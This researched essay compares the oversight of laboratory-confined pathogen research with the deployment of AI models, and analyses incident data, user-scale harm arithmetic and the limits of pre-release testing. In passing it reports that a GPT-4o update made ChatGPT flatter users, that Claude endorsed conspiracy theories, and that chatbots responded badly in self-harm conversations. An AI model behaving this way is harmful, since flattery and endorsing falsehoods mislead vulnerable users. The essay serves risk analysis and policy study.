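# Where AI Risk Arises: Public Deployment Compared with Laboratory-Confined Pathogen Research

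## How pathogen research is overseen and what AI policy took from it

Rules on biosafety, biosecurity and funding govern experiments with dangerous biological agents. Biosafety rules address accidents, such as a technician catching the disease she studies, while biosecurity rules address theft and deliberate misuse. Governments designed most of these rules around the laboratory, where researchers keep the agents. In recent years, artificial intelligence (AI) policymakers have drawn on them. The two fields are similar in that specialists know far more than officials, a mistake could be catastrophic, and nobody can confidently quantify the worst outcomes.

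AI developers build models such as chatbots to release them to the public, whereas a laboratory studying a flu virus tries to contain it, and its escape is a failure.

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, the first stage of a model's life, the developer adjusts the weights by running the program over large quantities of data. During internal deployment, only the developer uses the model. Some developers then offer staged access, letting in a small group of outside users and widening the group in steps. Public deployment, or release, begins when the developer makes the model available to the general public or to customers at large. Before release, the developer or someone it invites usually tests what the model can do and how it behaves, which is called pre-deployment evaluation. The stages can overlap, since staff may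 use an early version while training continues. A pathogen in a research project has no equivalent of staged access or public deployment, and stays in internal use until someone destroys it.

### Biosafety levels and select agents

A federal handbook describes the four biosafety levels at which American laboratories work and the practices for each. Level 1 covers microbes that do not make healthy adults ill, and people often handle them on an open bench. Level 2 covers moderate hazards. Level 3 covers agents that can cause serious disease when someone breathes them in, so air flows inward and staff work in ventilated cabinets. Level 4, for agents that are often fatal and have no good treatment, adds sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply.

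The biosafety level also determines how quickly an institution must report an accident. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, has rules for work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, an institution has 30 days to report a significant problem or a research-related illness. It must report immediately if a spill at level 2 overtly exposes someone, or if anyone is even potentially exposed at level 3 or 4. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing these rules with a policy that covers all biohazards and cuts red tape for low-risk work. Institutions would then have to report, among other things, any incident at level 3 or 4 and any release that could put the surrounding community at risk, according to NIH's table of the changes (2026). Both the current rules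 and the proposed policy apply to institutions as a condition of NIH funding.

The Federal Select Agent Program, by contrast, applies by law to nearly everyone who holds a listed agent, whoever funds the research. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, examines what AI regulators could learn from the program. The list has more than 80 pathogens and toxins. Nobody may possess, use or transfer one without registering with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or, for agricultural threats, its counterpart in the Department of Agriculture. The FBI runs background checks. Inspectors visit before registration, again every three years, and at least once in between, often unannounced. Laboratories audit their vials and keep written plans for security, biosafety and emergencies. Some experiments need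 separate permission, such as giving an agent a drug resistance it is not known to acquire naturally.

From 2003 through 2016, when about 300 entities were registered, the programme suspended or revoked 10 registrations. Between January 2014 and December 2021, it received 113 requests for experiments that might fall under the restrictions, found that 20 did, and denied 8 of those. Anderson-Samways and Acharya take these figures, along with interviews with three former CDC officials, as signs that the programme has made research safer. That reading seems fair, but the support for it is not strong. The counts show that inspectors act when they find something, but they don't measure how many infections or thefts the programme prevented, and the interviewees had all worked within the system they were judging. The evidence on how much the programme burdens researchers is also mixed. One interviewee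 described a researcher who faced a wait of about a year before registration.

An inspector can check a laboratory against a list with little dispute, but the list will not include a virus that someone engineers next year. Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider this a serious weakness, because the agents that could cause the worst pandemics may not exist yet. They prefer the Canadian approach, which keeps a list of known dangers but also requires laboratories doing potentially dangerous work with novel pathogens to obtain a licence and assess their own risks.

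### One experiment under the policy of July 2026

The United States Government's Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, dated 20 July 2026, replaced a 2024 policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens. It replaced a limited list of pathogens with a test based on consequences (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*).

The policy forbids federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The definition has two parts, and a project must meet both. First, work with a biological agent must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes:

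- greater harm from the agent
- disruption of immunity or of a vaccine's effect
- resistance to treatment or evasion of detection
- greater stability, transmissibility or ease of dissemination
- a change in the hosts or tissues it can infect
- greater susceptibility of a host population
- the recreation of an eradicated or extinct agent

Second, the work must be capable of "significant negative societal consequences", such as an uncontrolled outbreak that overwhelms hospitals, or large losses to farming. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson, who supports the ban, reads the ban as ruling out the resurrection of the 1918 flu and experiments like those in which Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka altered bird flu viruses.

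Research that only might produce such an outcome counts as potential dangerous gain-of-function research. Agencies may still fund it after review. Suppose a university virologist wants to grow a bird flu virus in human airway cells to measure how well a new drug stops it. The virus might adapt to human cells, even though she does not want it to.

Before she applies for funding, she must decide whether her project meets either definition and attest to her answer in writing. She concludes that it is potential dangerous gain-of-function research, so she and her university's institutional review entity write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. The review entity is a committee of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences and no conflict of interest in the project. A designated university official then certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is accurate and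 truthful.

If the agency is considering the proposal for funding, the virologist and the committee must produce a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must include changes to the experiment that will keep it from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research, such as using a weakened strain, as well as safeguards such as cybersecurity and restricted access to the laboratory. The agency sends the package to the independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole federal government. Its members range from microbiologists and biosafety specialists to people from law enforcement and national security. The agency makes the decision after receiving the panel's recommendation, which should arrive within 90 calendar days where practicable, and within 30 when an emergency or national security justifies a faster review.

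Once the work is funded, the university's committee checks at least once a year that the virologist is following her plan. If the risk rises, she should halt the work and notify the committee, the university's designated official and the agency, so that they can decide whether the plan needs changing. If the work may meet the full definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, she must stop immediately and notify them within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise and report this, she can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Her university may face the same penalties. Funding contracts must also make compliance material to the government's decision to pay, which matters under the False Claims Act.

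If she had instead answered "no" at the start, the funding agency would still evaluate her proposal and could disagree. After that, the main safeguard is an audit, in which the review body may randomly examine up to 25% of negative attestations each year. The policy sets no minimum, so how much the audit deters careless or dishonest answers will depend on how many the review body chooses to check.

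Much therefore depends on how a researcher reads the definitions. Under the policy, an outcome has "potential" when people with relevant expertise would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", rather than consider it technically possible but highly unlikely. Two competent virologists could easily disagree about a given project. Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). RAND, in *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), urged agencies to adopt objective criteria for what falls under the ban. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease specialists warn that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.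 Sharper criteria would ease the dispute over wording but would not settle whether the forbidden research is worth its risks.

### Whom the policy reaches, and when

Every check in that sequence applies to a project at an institution. The reviewers look at what the virologist plans to do, which agent the work involves, whose laboratory it will take place in and which colleagues will take part. If the checks work, the research does not harm the public, and no one in the sequence is responsible for monitoring whether it does.

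The policy also binds only through federal money. A university that takes any federal life-science funding must look for potential and actual dangerous gain-of-function research on its premises that others fund, and report it to its main funding agency every year. The policy encourages the university to prevent and stop dangerous gain-of-function research, but bans only federal support for it. It strongly encourages companies with no federal funding to adopt equivalent procedures and warns that not doing so may affect their future eligibility. The United States Government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research at American entities will require further action by statute. The select agent rules still apply to a company without federal funding if its agent is on the list.

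Another exception, the one closest to AI, covers purely computational work. The policy does not prohibit researchers from building software that designs novel biological agents, or from using it to design one, unless a country, institution or person of concern takes part. Oversight begins when a proposal includes plans to physically create or modify the agent. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, but the policy stops short of an outright ban on AI in hazardous biological projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

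Much of this had still not been implemented in the autumn of 2026. The deadlines run from 20 July. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, and universities have until 16 January 2027 to form their committees. (Another passage of the policy gives agencies 180 days for their guidance, until 16 January, but NIH works to the shorter deadline.) NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, keeps an earlier suspension in place for projects that NIH has flagged until the agency has its own requirements. The law firm Jones Day (2026) summarised the policy on 17 November, the day the guidance was due, and mentioned no guidance from any agency. This is weak evidence, since a newsletter can omit things. But unless the agencies have acted since, the virologist's route to funding had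 still not been put into practice in December 2026, and her project, if NIH had flagged it earlier, remained on hold.

### Why the checks sit at the laboratory

The argument for concentrating effort before an escape is based on how infections multiply. Let R be the average number of people each infected person infects. If R stays constant, one case leads to R new cases in the first round, R² in the second, and Rⁿ in round n. If R is 2, the tenth round brings 1,024 new cases and the twentieth just over a million. At roughly three days per round, as with flu, twenty rounds take about two months. If R is 0.8, the chain dies out after an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 cases, including the first.

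Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or change their behaviour, so Rⁿ describes only the early phase, which is the one that matters here. Once R exceeds 1, ordinary contact between people is enough to make the outbreak grow, without any further decision by the laboratory or by anyone who wishes harm. A safeguard that prevents the first infection prevents the entire chain, but by round ten there are a thousand new cases to contain.

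In 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health-security specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the pandemic risk from laboratory infections in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. Select agent records showed four infections of workers in fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. They used models of how flu spreads to estimate a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would set off a wide outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 0.01% to 0.1% that a laboratory working on a readily transmissible new flu would start a pandemic in a given year. Lipsitch and Inglesby then multiplied this by the number of deaths such a pandemic might cause, which gave an expected toll of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

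The expected toll is a very small chance multiplied by an enormous loss of life, so in almost every year such a laboratory would cause no deaths. The top of the range is 700 times the bottom, mostly because nobody knows how deadly an engineered flu would be in people.

Fouchier, whose experiments were among those at issue, replied in 2015 that the calculation used an accident rate from laboratories unlike his. His staff worked with extra containment, vaccination and quarantine plans, and a virus that passes between ferrets may not pass between humans. After reducing the risk for each of these factors, he estimated that his laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. His objection to the accident rate was fair, since the recorded infections did not involve flu. But a figure longer than the age of the universe should raise suspicion about his method. Multiplying the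 effects of the safeguards assumes that they fail independently, and a mislabelled vial can defeat several at once. The dispute is about whether a careful laboratory should estimate its risk from the record of laboratories in general or from its own precautions. An AI developer judging the safety of a new model faces much the same choice, with a shorter record to draw on.

### What lies outside the laboratory

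The term "laboratory-confined" describes the safeguards better than the danger, because pandemics also begin outside laboratories. In 2012 Anthony Fauci, who then led the US institute for infectious disease research, defended the bird flu experiments by arguing that a pandemic was more likely to occur in nature and that scientists needed to stay ahead of it. Wain-Hobson attacks this argument in *The Fauci factor*, objecting that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits before the experiments and that virologists have never predicted a pandemic. His criticism concerns whether the research helps. It does not dispute that nature also produces outbreaks, which laboratory inspections cannot prevent. But the natural risk does not refute Lipsitch and Inglesby's argument, because they were estimating the additional risk from the research.

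Knowledge gets out as well, usually because scientists publish it. The July policy partly accounts for this. Its definition of serious societal harm can include an information hazard (knowledge that is dangerous in itself), and a risk mitigation plan can cover disclosure to journals before a manuscript is submitted. However, editors need only "consider" a stricter review. Once a method is published, the author's committee cannot control who reads it. In this respect, a published protocol is more like a released AI model than a virus in a freezer.

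Someone with a genetic sequence can also order the DNA by post. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, describes the companies that make the DNA as the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists. These companies previously compared orders with a government list. Under a federal standard due on 13 October 2026, they were to begin catching sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, but the guidance needed to make this workable had not appeared by 2 October. Like the July policy, the new standard gives up the convenience of a list to catch dangers that no list contains, so someone has to judge what an unfamiliar sequence does. The supplier does this screening, outside the laboratory that will use the DNA.

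### What AI developers and policy analysts borrowed

The most visible use of biosafety ideas in AI policy came from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels based loosely on biosafety levels. Level 1 was for models that pose no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered the chatbots of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but added little to what a search engine offered. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic committed to stricter safeguards as a model's abilities reached a higher level.

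Biosafety levels never fit AI exactly. A biosafety officer usually knows what a virus can do before it arrives and assigns it to a suitable laboratory. An AI developer has to train a model and then test it to find out which level it belongs to, and under Anthropic's policy the developer did the grading. Anthropic also divided its safeguards into containment, against the risks of merely possessing a powerful model, and deployment, against the risks of letting people use it. Containment has a clear precedent in the locked laboratory, but the biosafety handbook has no equivalent of deployment safeguards because laboratories do not release their pathogens to customers.

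Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, but kept the idea of a threshold of dangerous ability. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic still judged the models against a named threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and concluded that they had not crossed it. The rewritten policy did weaken the obligation to stop. Semafor's February 2026 article *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had withdrawn its earlier pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. A virologist under the July policy, by contrast, must stop work first and argue her case afterwards.

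Anderson-Samways and Acharya, looking for lessons for governments, saw the select agent programme as a precedent for licensing AI developers, with licences required only for high-risk work so that ordinary projects avoid the burden. They also saw evidence that federal inspectors can audit a difficult technical field if they receive continuous training, though they doubted that governments could hire AI experts as readily as biologists. They favoured checklists for known hazards with known remedies and case-by-case assessment for the rest. Where even experts cannot estimate a risk, they suggested several independent layers of protection, more investment in safety, or slowing or pausing development until better assessments exist.

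Their argument for regulating development as well as deployment depends on where the risk arises. A senior official at a high-containment laboratory told them that in most regulated fields, such as cars or financial markets, the risk comes from the finished product, whereas with select agents it comes from an ingredient that researchers handle from the first day. Some of the risk from AI also arises during development, since someone can steal or leak a dangerous model before its release and, more speculatively, a model might acquire harmful aims during training. A licence for development would address those cases. It would do much less about a chatbot that passes its developer's tests and then gives bad medical advice to a member of the public, where the risk comes from the finished product, as it does with cars.

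## How harm grows with the number of users

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of a million. Its developer could run thousands of test conversations before release and never see the fault. If 500 million people then each held one conversation a day, the unchanged chatbot would give dangerous medical advice about 500 times a day.

The relation is a multiplication:

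expected harm = exposure × harm rate × severity

Expected harm is the product of exposure, harm rate and severity. Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, counted in users, conversations or tasks done by agents (AI programs that carry out many steps on their own). The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. Severity is the average loss per event, in money, injuries or deaths. Expected harm can therefore rise even when a developer lowers its model's harm rate. If the harm rate halves, use triples and severity stays the same, expected harm rises by 50%.

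Under the formula, harm does not spread by itself as an infection does. A chatbot's harm grows because more people use it, and AI is easier to manage in that respect because the developer can track the number of users. But a popular model already has hundreds of millions of users on the day a new fault appears, whereas a virus has to reach people through a chain of contacts.

### When one fault reaches everyone

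If conversations go wrong independently, harm grows in proportion to use. But everyone on the same version of a model depends on the same weights, so one fault can affect all of them at the same time. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Another example is a mislabelled vial that defeats several laboratory safeguards at once.

Suppose two chatbots each have 100 million users. Every user of the first has an independent one-in-a-million chance of serious harm each week, so an average of 100 people are harmed a week, and the number is between 70 and 130 in nearly every week. The second chatbot is updated weekly, and each update has a 1% chance of carrying a fault that harms one user in 10,000 before the developer fixes it. The average is also 100 people a week (100 million × 0.01 × 0.0001), but in 99 weeks out of 100 nobody is harmed, and in the other week 10,000 people are. The second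 developer has about a 59% chance of going a year without a harmful update, and could easily conclude from such a year that its updates are safe.

Sending each update to 1% of users first would cut the number of people a faulty update harms in a week from 10,000 to 100, provided someone notices the harm before the update goes to everyone else. This works for faults that show up within days but does little about those that take months to hurt anybody.

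OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that an update to ChatGPT's default model made responses that fell short of the company's mental health guidelines 65% to 80% less common in real traffic. An update can make behaviour worse just as quickly, as when a change to the GPT-4o model in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI's estimate is good evidence that a single change can alter a product's behaviour for everyone, but it does not show how often such changes do harm.

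### ChatGPT users in distress

The same post, from October 2025, contains some of the few public figures on how many people bring a serious problem to a chatbot. OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap.

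Platformer, a technology newsletter, put the number of weekly users at more than 800 million. The calculation is then

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

with signs of suicidal planning, and about 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. By February 2026 the number of weekly users had passed 900 million, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), but the company gave no new percentages. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), published in August, therefore applied the old 0.15% to the new total and arrived at more than 1.35 million people. The increase comes entirely from the growth in users and assumes that the share in distress stayed the same.

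The share is uncertain because OpenAI was trying to detect something rare. Suppose one user in 1,000 shows signs of suicidal planning, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 800 people correctly and 999 wrongly. The reported share would be 0.18%, and more than half of the people counted in it would have been flagged by mistake. A slightly stricter detector would give a very different number, which is why OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

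Even a perfect detector would measure how many users need help rather than how many ChatGPT has harmed. Many of the 1.2 million people in distress would have been in distress if ChatGPT had never existed, and some probably got useful help from it. Estimating harm would also require knowing how often the model responds badly, how often a bad response leaves someone worse off than what they would have done instead, and how serious the result is.

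OpenAI published something close to the first of these numbers. In an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated model met the company's guidelines 91% of the time, and the previous one 77%. OpenAI chose those conversations because models tend to fail on them, and it says that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million would not give the number of bad responses a week. The clinicians it consulted also disagreed about some responses, with their ratings matching 71% to 77% of the time.

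The second number is even harder to estimate. NPR reported on Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her best friend found on her laptop nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT therapist named Harry. Her human therapist had not known that she was suicidal. Perhaps the chatbot made it easier for her to hide her state from people who could have helped, or perhaps she would have told nobody anyway. Weekly percentages cannot settle this kind of question, which courts face in the lawsuits over chatbot deaths.

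### What incident databases record

Incident reports are another source of evidence about where AI harm arises. The public and experts submit reports, mostly from the news, to the AI Incident Database. In one copy of the database, 988 incidents are labelled by timing: 958 post-deployment, 22 pre-deployment and 8 other. MIT's AI Incident Tracker also puts 2% of incidents before deployment, and the share does not exceed a few percent in any year. However, the tracker classifies reports from the same database, so its result is not independent confirmation.

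People who write about AI risk give more attention to the period before release than news reports of incidents do. MIT's AI Risk Repository collects risks described in the literature, whether or not they have happened. In one edition, 13% of them arose before deployment and 62% after, with the rest unclear or spanning both. The difference between the two sets of percentages could mean either that these writers worry about things that rarely happen or that things happen before release that do not reach the news.

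Language models assign the tracker's labels, because there are too many reports for people to classify carefully. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a check of this method on ten incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research labelled each incident separately and then agreed on final labels. Eight models labelled the same incidents. On questions of cause, which include timing, every model matched the final labels more often than the two reviewers had matched each other.

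This is less reassuring than it sounds, because if only 2% of incidents occur before deployment, a sample of ten will usually contain none, and a model that labelled every incident "post-deployment" would then get a perfect score for timing. The check also showed that human reviewers agreed only weakly on the severity of harm, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the risk levels of the EU's AI Act, four of the eight models did worse than chance. After the team rewrote the instructions, the best model matched the human reviewers, but the team tested it on the same ten incidents it had used to rewrite them.

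The timing label is based on when a risk arises, and deployment here means use by end users rather than only by developers. Suppose a hiring program learns a bias from its training data and rejects qualified applicants two years later. The harm occurs after release, but the developer might have prevented it beforehand. A large post-deployment share therefore doesn't show how much of the harm better testing could have prevented.

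The larger problem is that public events are more likely to enter the database than events inside companies. A journalist can try a public chatbot or find a fake video online, but outsiders learn of an employee's mishap with an unreleased model, or a test that goes wrong, only if the company or a victim discloses it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) adds that databases built on news favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over chronic and diffuse ones.

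Far more use also takes place after release than before it, which makes the 2% hard to interpret even if the record were complete. If one ten-thousandth of all AI use happened inside developers, then with 22 incidents before release and 958 after it, the number of incidents per unit of use would be about 230 times higher before release. That fraction is invented, and the true ratio would be very hard to establish, but the example shows that the timing labels are compatible with internal use being much more dangerous per hour than public use.

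Incident counts also give a chatbot's false quotation the same weight as a death. In the estimate of pandemic risk from flu laboratories, nearly all the expected harm came from an event that would not occur in most years. A decade of AI incidents without a catastrophe would be likely whether the yearly chance of catastrophe were one in a thousand or one in a million. The databases are therefore good evidence that most publicly known harm occurs after release, but poor evidence about where the worst harm would begin.

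### Counting use as well as harm

Mengesha and colleagues argue that the number of recorded incidents mixes up how often AI causes harm, how widely people use it and how readily anyone reports the harm. They propose estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods and dividing one by the other to see whether the harm rate rose or fell. The result places a type of harm on one of four trajectories:

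| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm rate | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Urgent investigation, possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Continued monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protection for the people still affected |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continuing what seems to work |

If the data cannot support a judgement, the type of harm stays unclassified.

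The worked example concerns how often a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when Americans turned to it about them. The incident databases were little help. A language model found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. It estimated the number of harmful conversations behind those 12 entries at anywhere from about 10,000 to 110,000. Six of the 12 concerned individual cases, three reported safety tests of chatbots, and three summarised a wider problem, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users.

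So Mengesha and colleagues built an estimate from other sources. They used ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of chatbot web traffic and the proportion of its users in the United States to calculate that the country's weekly chatbot users grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% to the whole period, which gave roughly 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They assumed from OpenAI's test results that 60% of responses were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. At those rates, there were about 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

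The number of bad responses thus rose by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled. The harm rate fell from 60% to about 33%, or 0.55 times its earlier level. (The paper inverts the fraction as 3/1.7, but its answer is right.) Mengesha and colleagues classify the trajectory as mitigating despite the increase in bad responses. A regulator who looked only at totals would think chatbots were getting more dangerous, but the rate alone might obscure the additional 1.6 million bad responses.

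The totals are unreliable because they apply failure rates from deliberately difficult tests to everyday conversations. The trend is more reliable, since an error that inflates both years' totals by the same factor cancels out in the ratio between them, but the inflation may differ between years. The assumed shares imply that bad responses became 87% less common between GPT-4o and the model of October 2025, whereas clinicians who graded difficult self-harm conversations for OpenAI found a 52% reduction. The harm rate therefore probably fell by less than the estimate suggests. When Mengesha and colleagues simulated their own uncertainty, the trajectory was mitigating 58.6% of the time, unclassifiable 31.6% and escalating 9.8%. Those percentages do not account for the possibility that ChatGPT's figures are wrong for other chatbots, such as the companion apps popular with teenagers.

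Self-driving cars allow a better test, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and mileage annually. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen et al., 2026) compared those collision reports with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database between 2019 and early 2025. The correlation between the monthly figures was 0.123, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised it only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

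Abraham and colleagues also assigned each month to a phase, such as "rapid expansion", once using the news-based incidents and once using the official collisions. The two sets of phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Some of the mismatch may arise because the database includes supervised Tesla cars and a few incidents outside California. Even so, anyone relying on news reports could hardly have told when collisions were becoming more common.

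Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of incidents stayed roughly flat, while incidents per million autonomous miles appeared to decline. Abraham and colleagues conclude that increased driving, rather than increased danger, explains the incident numbers. The data are consistent with this conclusion, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the rate had not changed, a trend at least this strong would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time.

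Most AI products have no equivalent of mileage reports. For deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio of real people), Abraham and colleagues had to estimate exposure from the number of people who had bookmarked ("starred") eight popular tools on the software-sharing site GitHub. Star counts don't measure how many fake videos people made or how many people those videos deceived. Developers of hosted chatbots do have counts of users and conversations. Publishing those counts by country and age group would improve estimates like the one for self-harm far more than another hundred news reports would.

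### Misuse, ordinary failure and slow harm

The formula applies differently depending on how the harm arises. When a customer misuses a model, the people at risk are the customer's targets, who may never have used AI. A fraudster counts as one user but can have thousands of victims.

According to MIT, malicious use is the largest category of recent incidents, and the great majority of those cases involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The share of incidents involving fraud rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and tools that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents. Over the whole history of the AI Incident Database, however, incidents in which a system lacked the ability or reliability its task required outnumber those of fraud, scams and manipulation, by 253 to 193 in the copy with 988 timing labels. Visibility may account for part of the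 recent shift, since a fake video of a celebrity selling an investment scheme works only if people see it.

Spies, by contrast, try not to be noticed, so their use of AI usually becomes public only if the developer or a victim investigates and publishes the findings. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted what it described as the first cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Mengesha and colleagues could not place cyberattacks or deepfake scams on any trajectory, because attackers do not declare what they are doing and failed attacks go unreported.

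Misuse can also continue after a developer has lost the ability to stop it. Uber suspended all its autonomous driving after one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Abraham and colleagues observe that nobody could do the same for deepfake tools, because people had already copied the software thousands of times.

In ordinary use, harm is unintended and comes from the product failing. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens and promised to notify parents of dangerous conversations. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, OpenAI disputed the test, saying that alerts can take hours to become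 active after accounts are linked and that the testers may have finished too soon. Common Sense Media, the non-profit behind the assessment, replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

A dozen accounts can reveal a fault that affects every new account, since any one of them would show it, but they are far too few to measure a fault that affects one family in 10,000. If Common Sense Media is right, the gap in the alerts is a common-mode failure. If OpenAI is right, the gap is confined to the first hours, although a parent who has just switched on the alerts is unlikely to expect one.

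Slow harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, seldom produce a reportable event. The five largest of the AI Incident Database's seven risk categories contain 948 of the 988 incidents, which leaves at most 40 for the two that cover over-reliance on AI and AI's social and economic effects. Averages can also hide these harms. In OpenAI's first report on teenage use, published in October 2026, the average was under 15 minutes a day, but nearly 2% of teenagers may use ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. Dependence is most likely to develop in this group.

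Researchers can look for slow harms in users' conversations with AI. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used privacy-preserving software to search 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgement or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one in 300, or some 5,000 conversations in the sample, involved a severely vulnerable user.

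These are mostly measures of potential harm, because the software could rarely detect what people did afterwards. But it did find some users who had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later regretted it, and others who had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe problems appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues, a team led by Anthropic researchers, do not know why. The models may have changed, or different users may have started leaving ratings.

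Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations the software flagged as potentially harmful. A developer that relied on complaints would therefore miss many of these conversations, and one that trained its model on user approval could make the problem worse. Privacy restrictions limited the team to examining single conversations, so it might have missed a user who grew slightly more dependent on Claude each week for a year.

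## Why tests before release miss harms that appear in use

Most of the harms that researchers find in users' conversations could in principle appear first in test conversations. Before release, developers test a model on thousands of prompts, ask specialists to provoke it into misbehaving (red teaming), and have experienced staff try it. If nothing goes wrong, they still have to judge how far to trust that result.

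### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, and a developer runs n independent test conversations. Each has a chance of 1 − p of going well, so all n go well with a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer who has seen no failures can ask how large p could be before a clean result becomes surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance below 5%, so the limit is where

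(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

For 10,000 clean test conversations, the bound is 0.0003. If the public then holds a billion conversations with the model, the test result is compatible with anywhere from zero to 300,000 failures, because the rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate. A one-in-a-million fault, like the dangerous medical advice in the earlier example, has only about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests. The developer would need 3 million clean conversations to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in a million. The same arithmetic applies to drug trials, which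 have far fewer participants.

In practice, the bound is often looser than 3/n. Because there are so many test conversations, another AI model usually grades them. If that grader misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. The trials also may not be independent. Suppose a developer generates 10,000 prompts from 50 templates, and the tested model fails on either every version of a template or none. The test then amounts to 50 trials, and the bound is 6%.

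### Forecasting from near misses

Counting only failures loses information, because some prompts that passed may have come close to failing. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt might produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer the next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of the harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. They use it to predict failures that are unlikely to appear in a small test.

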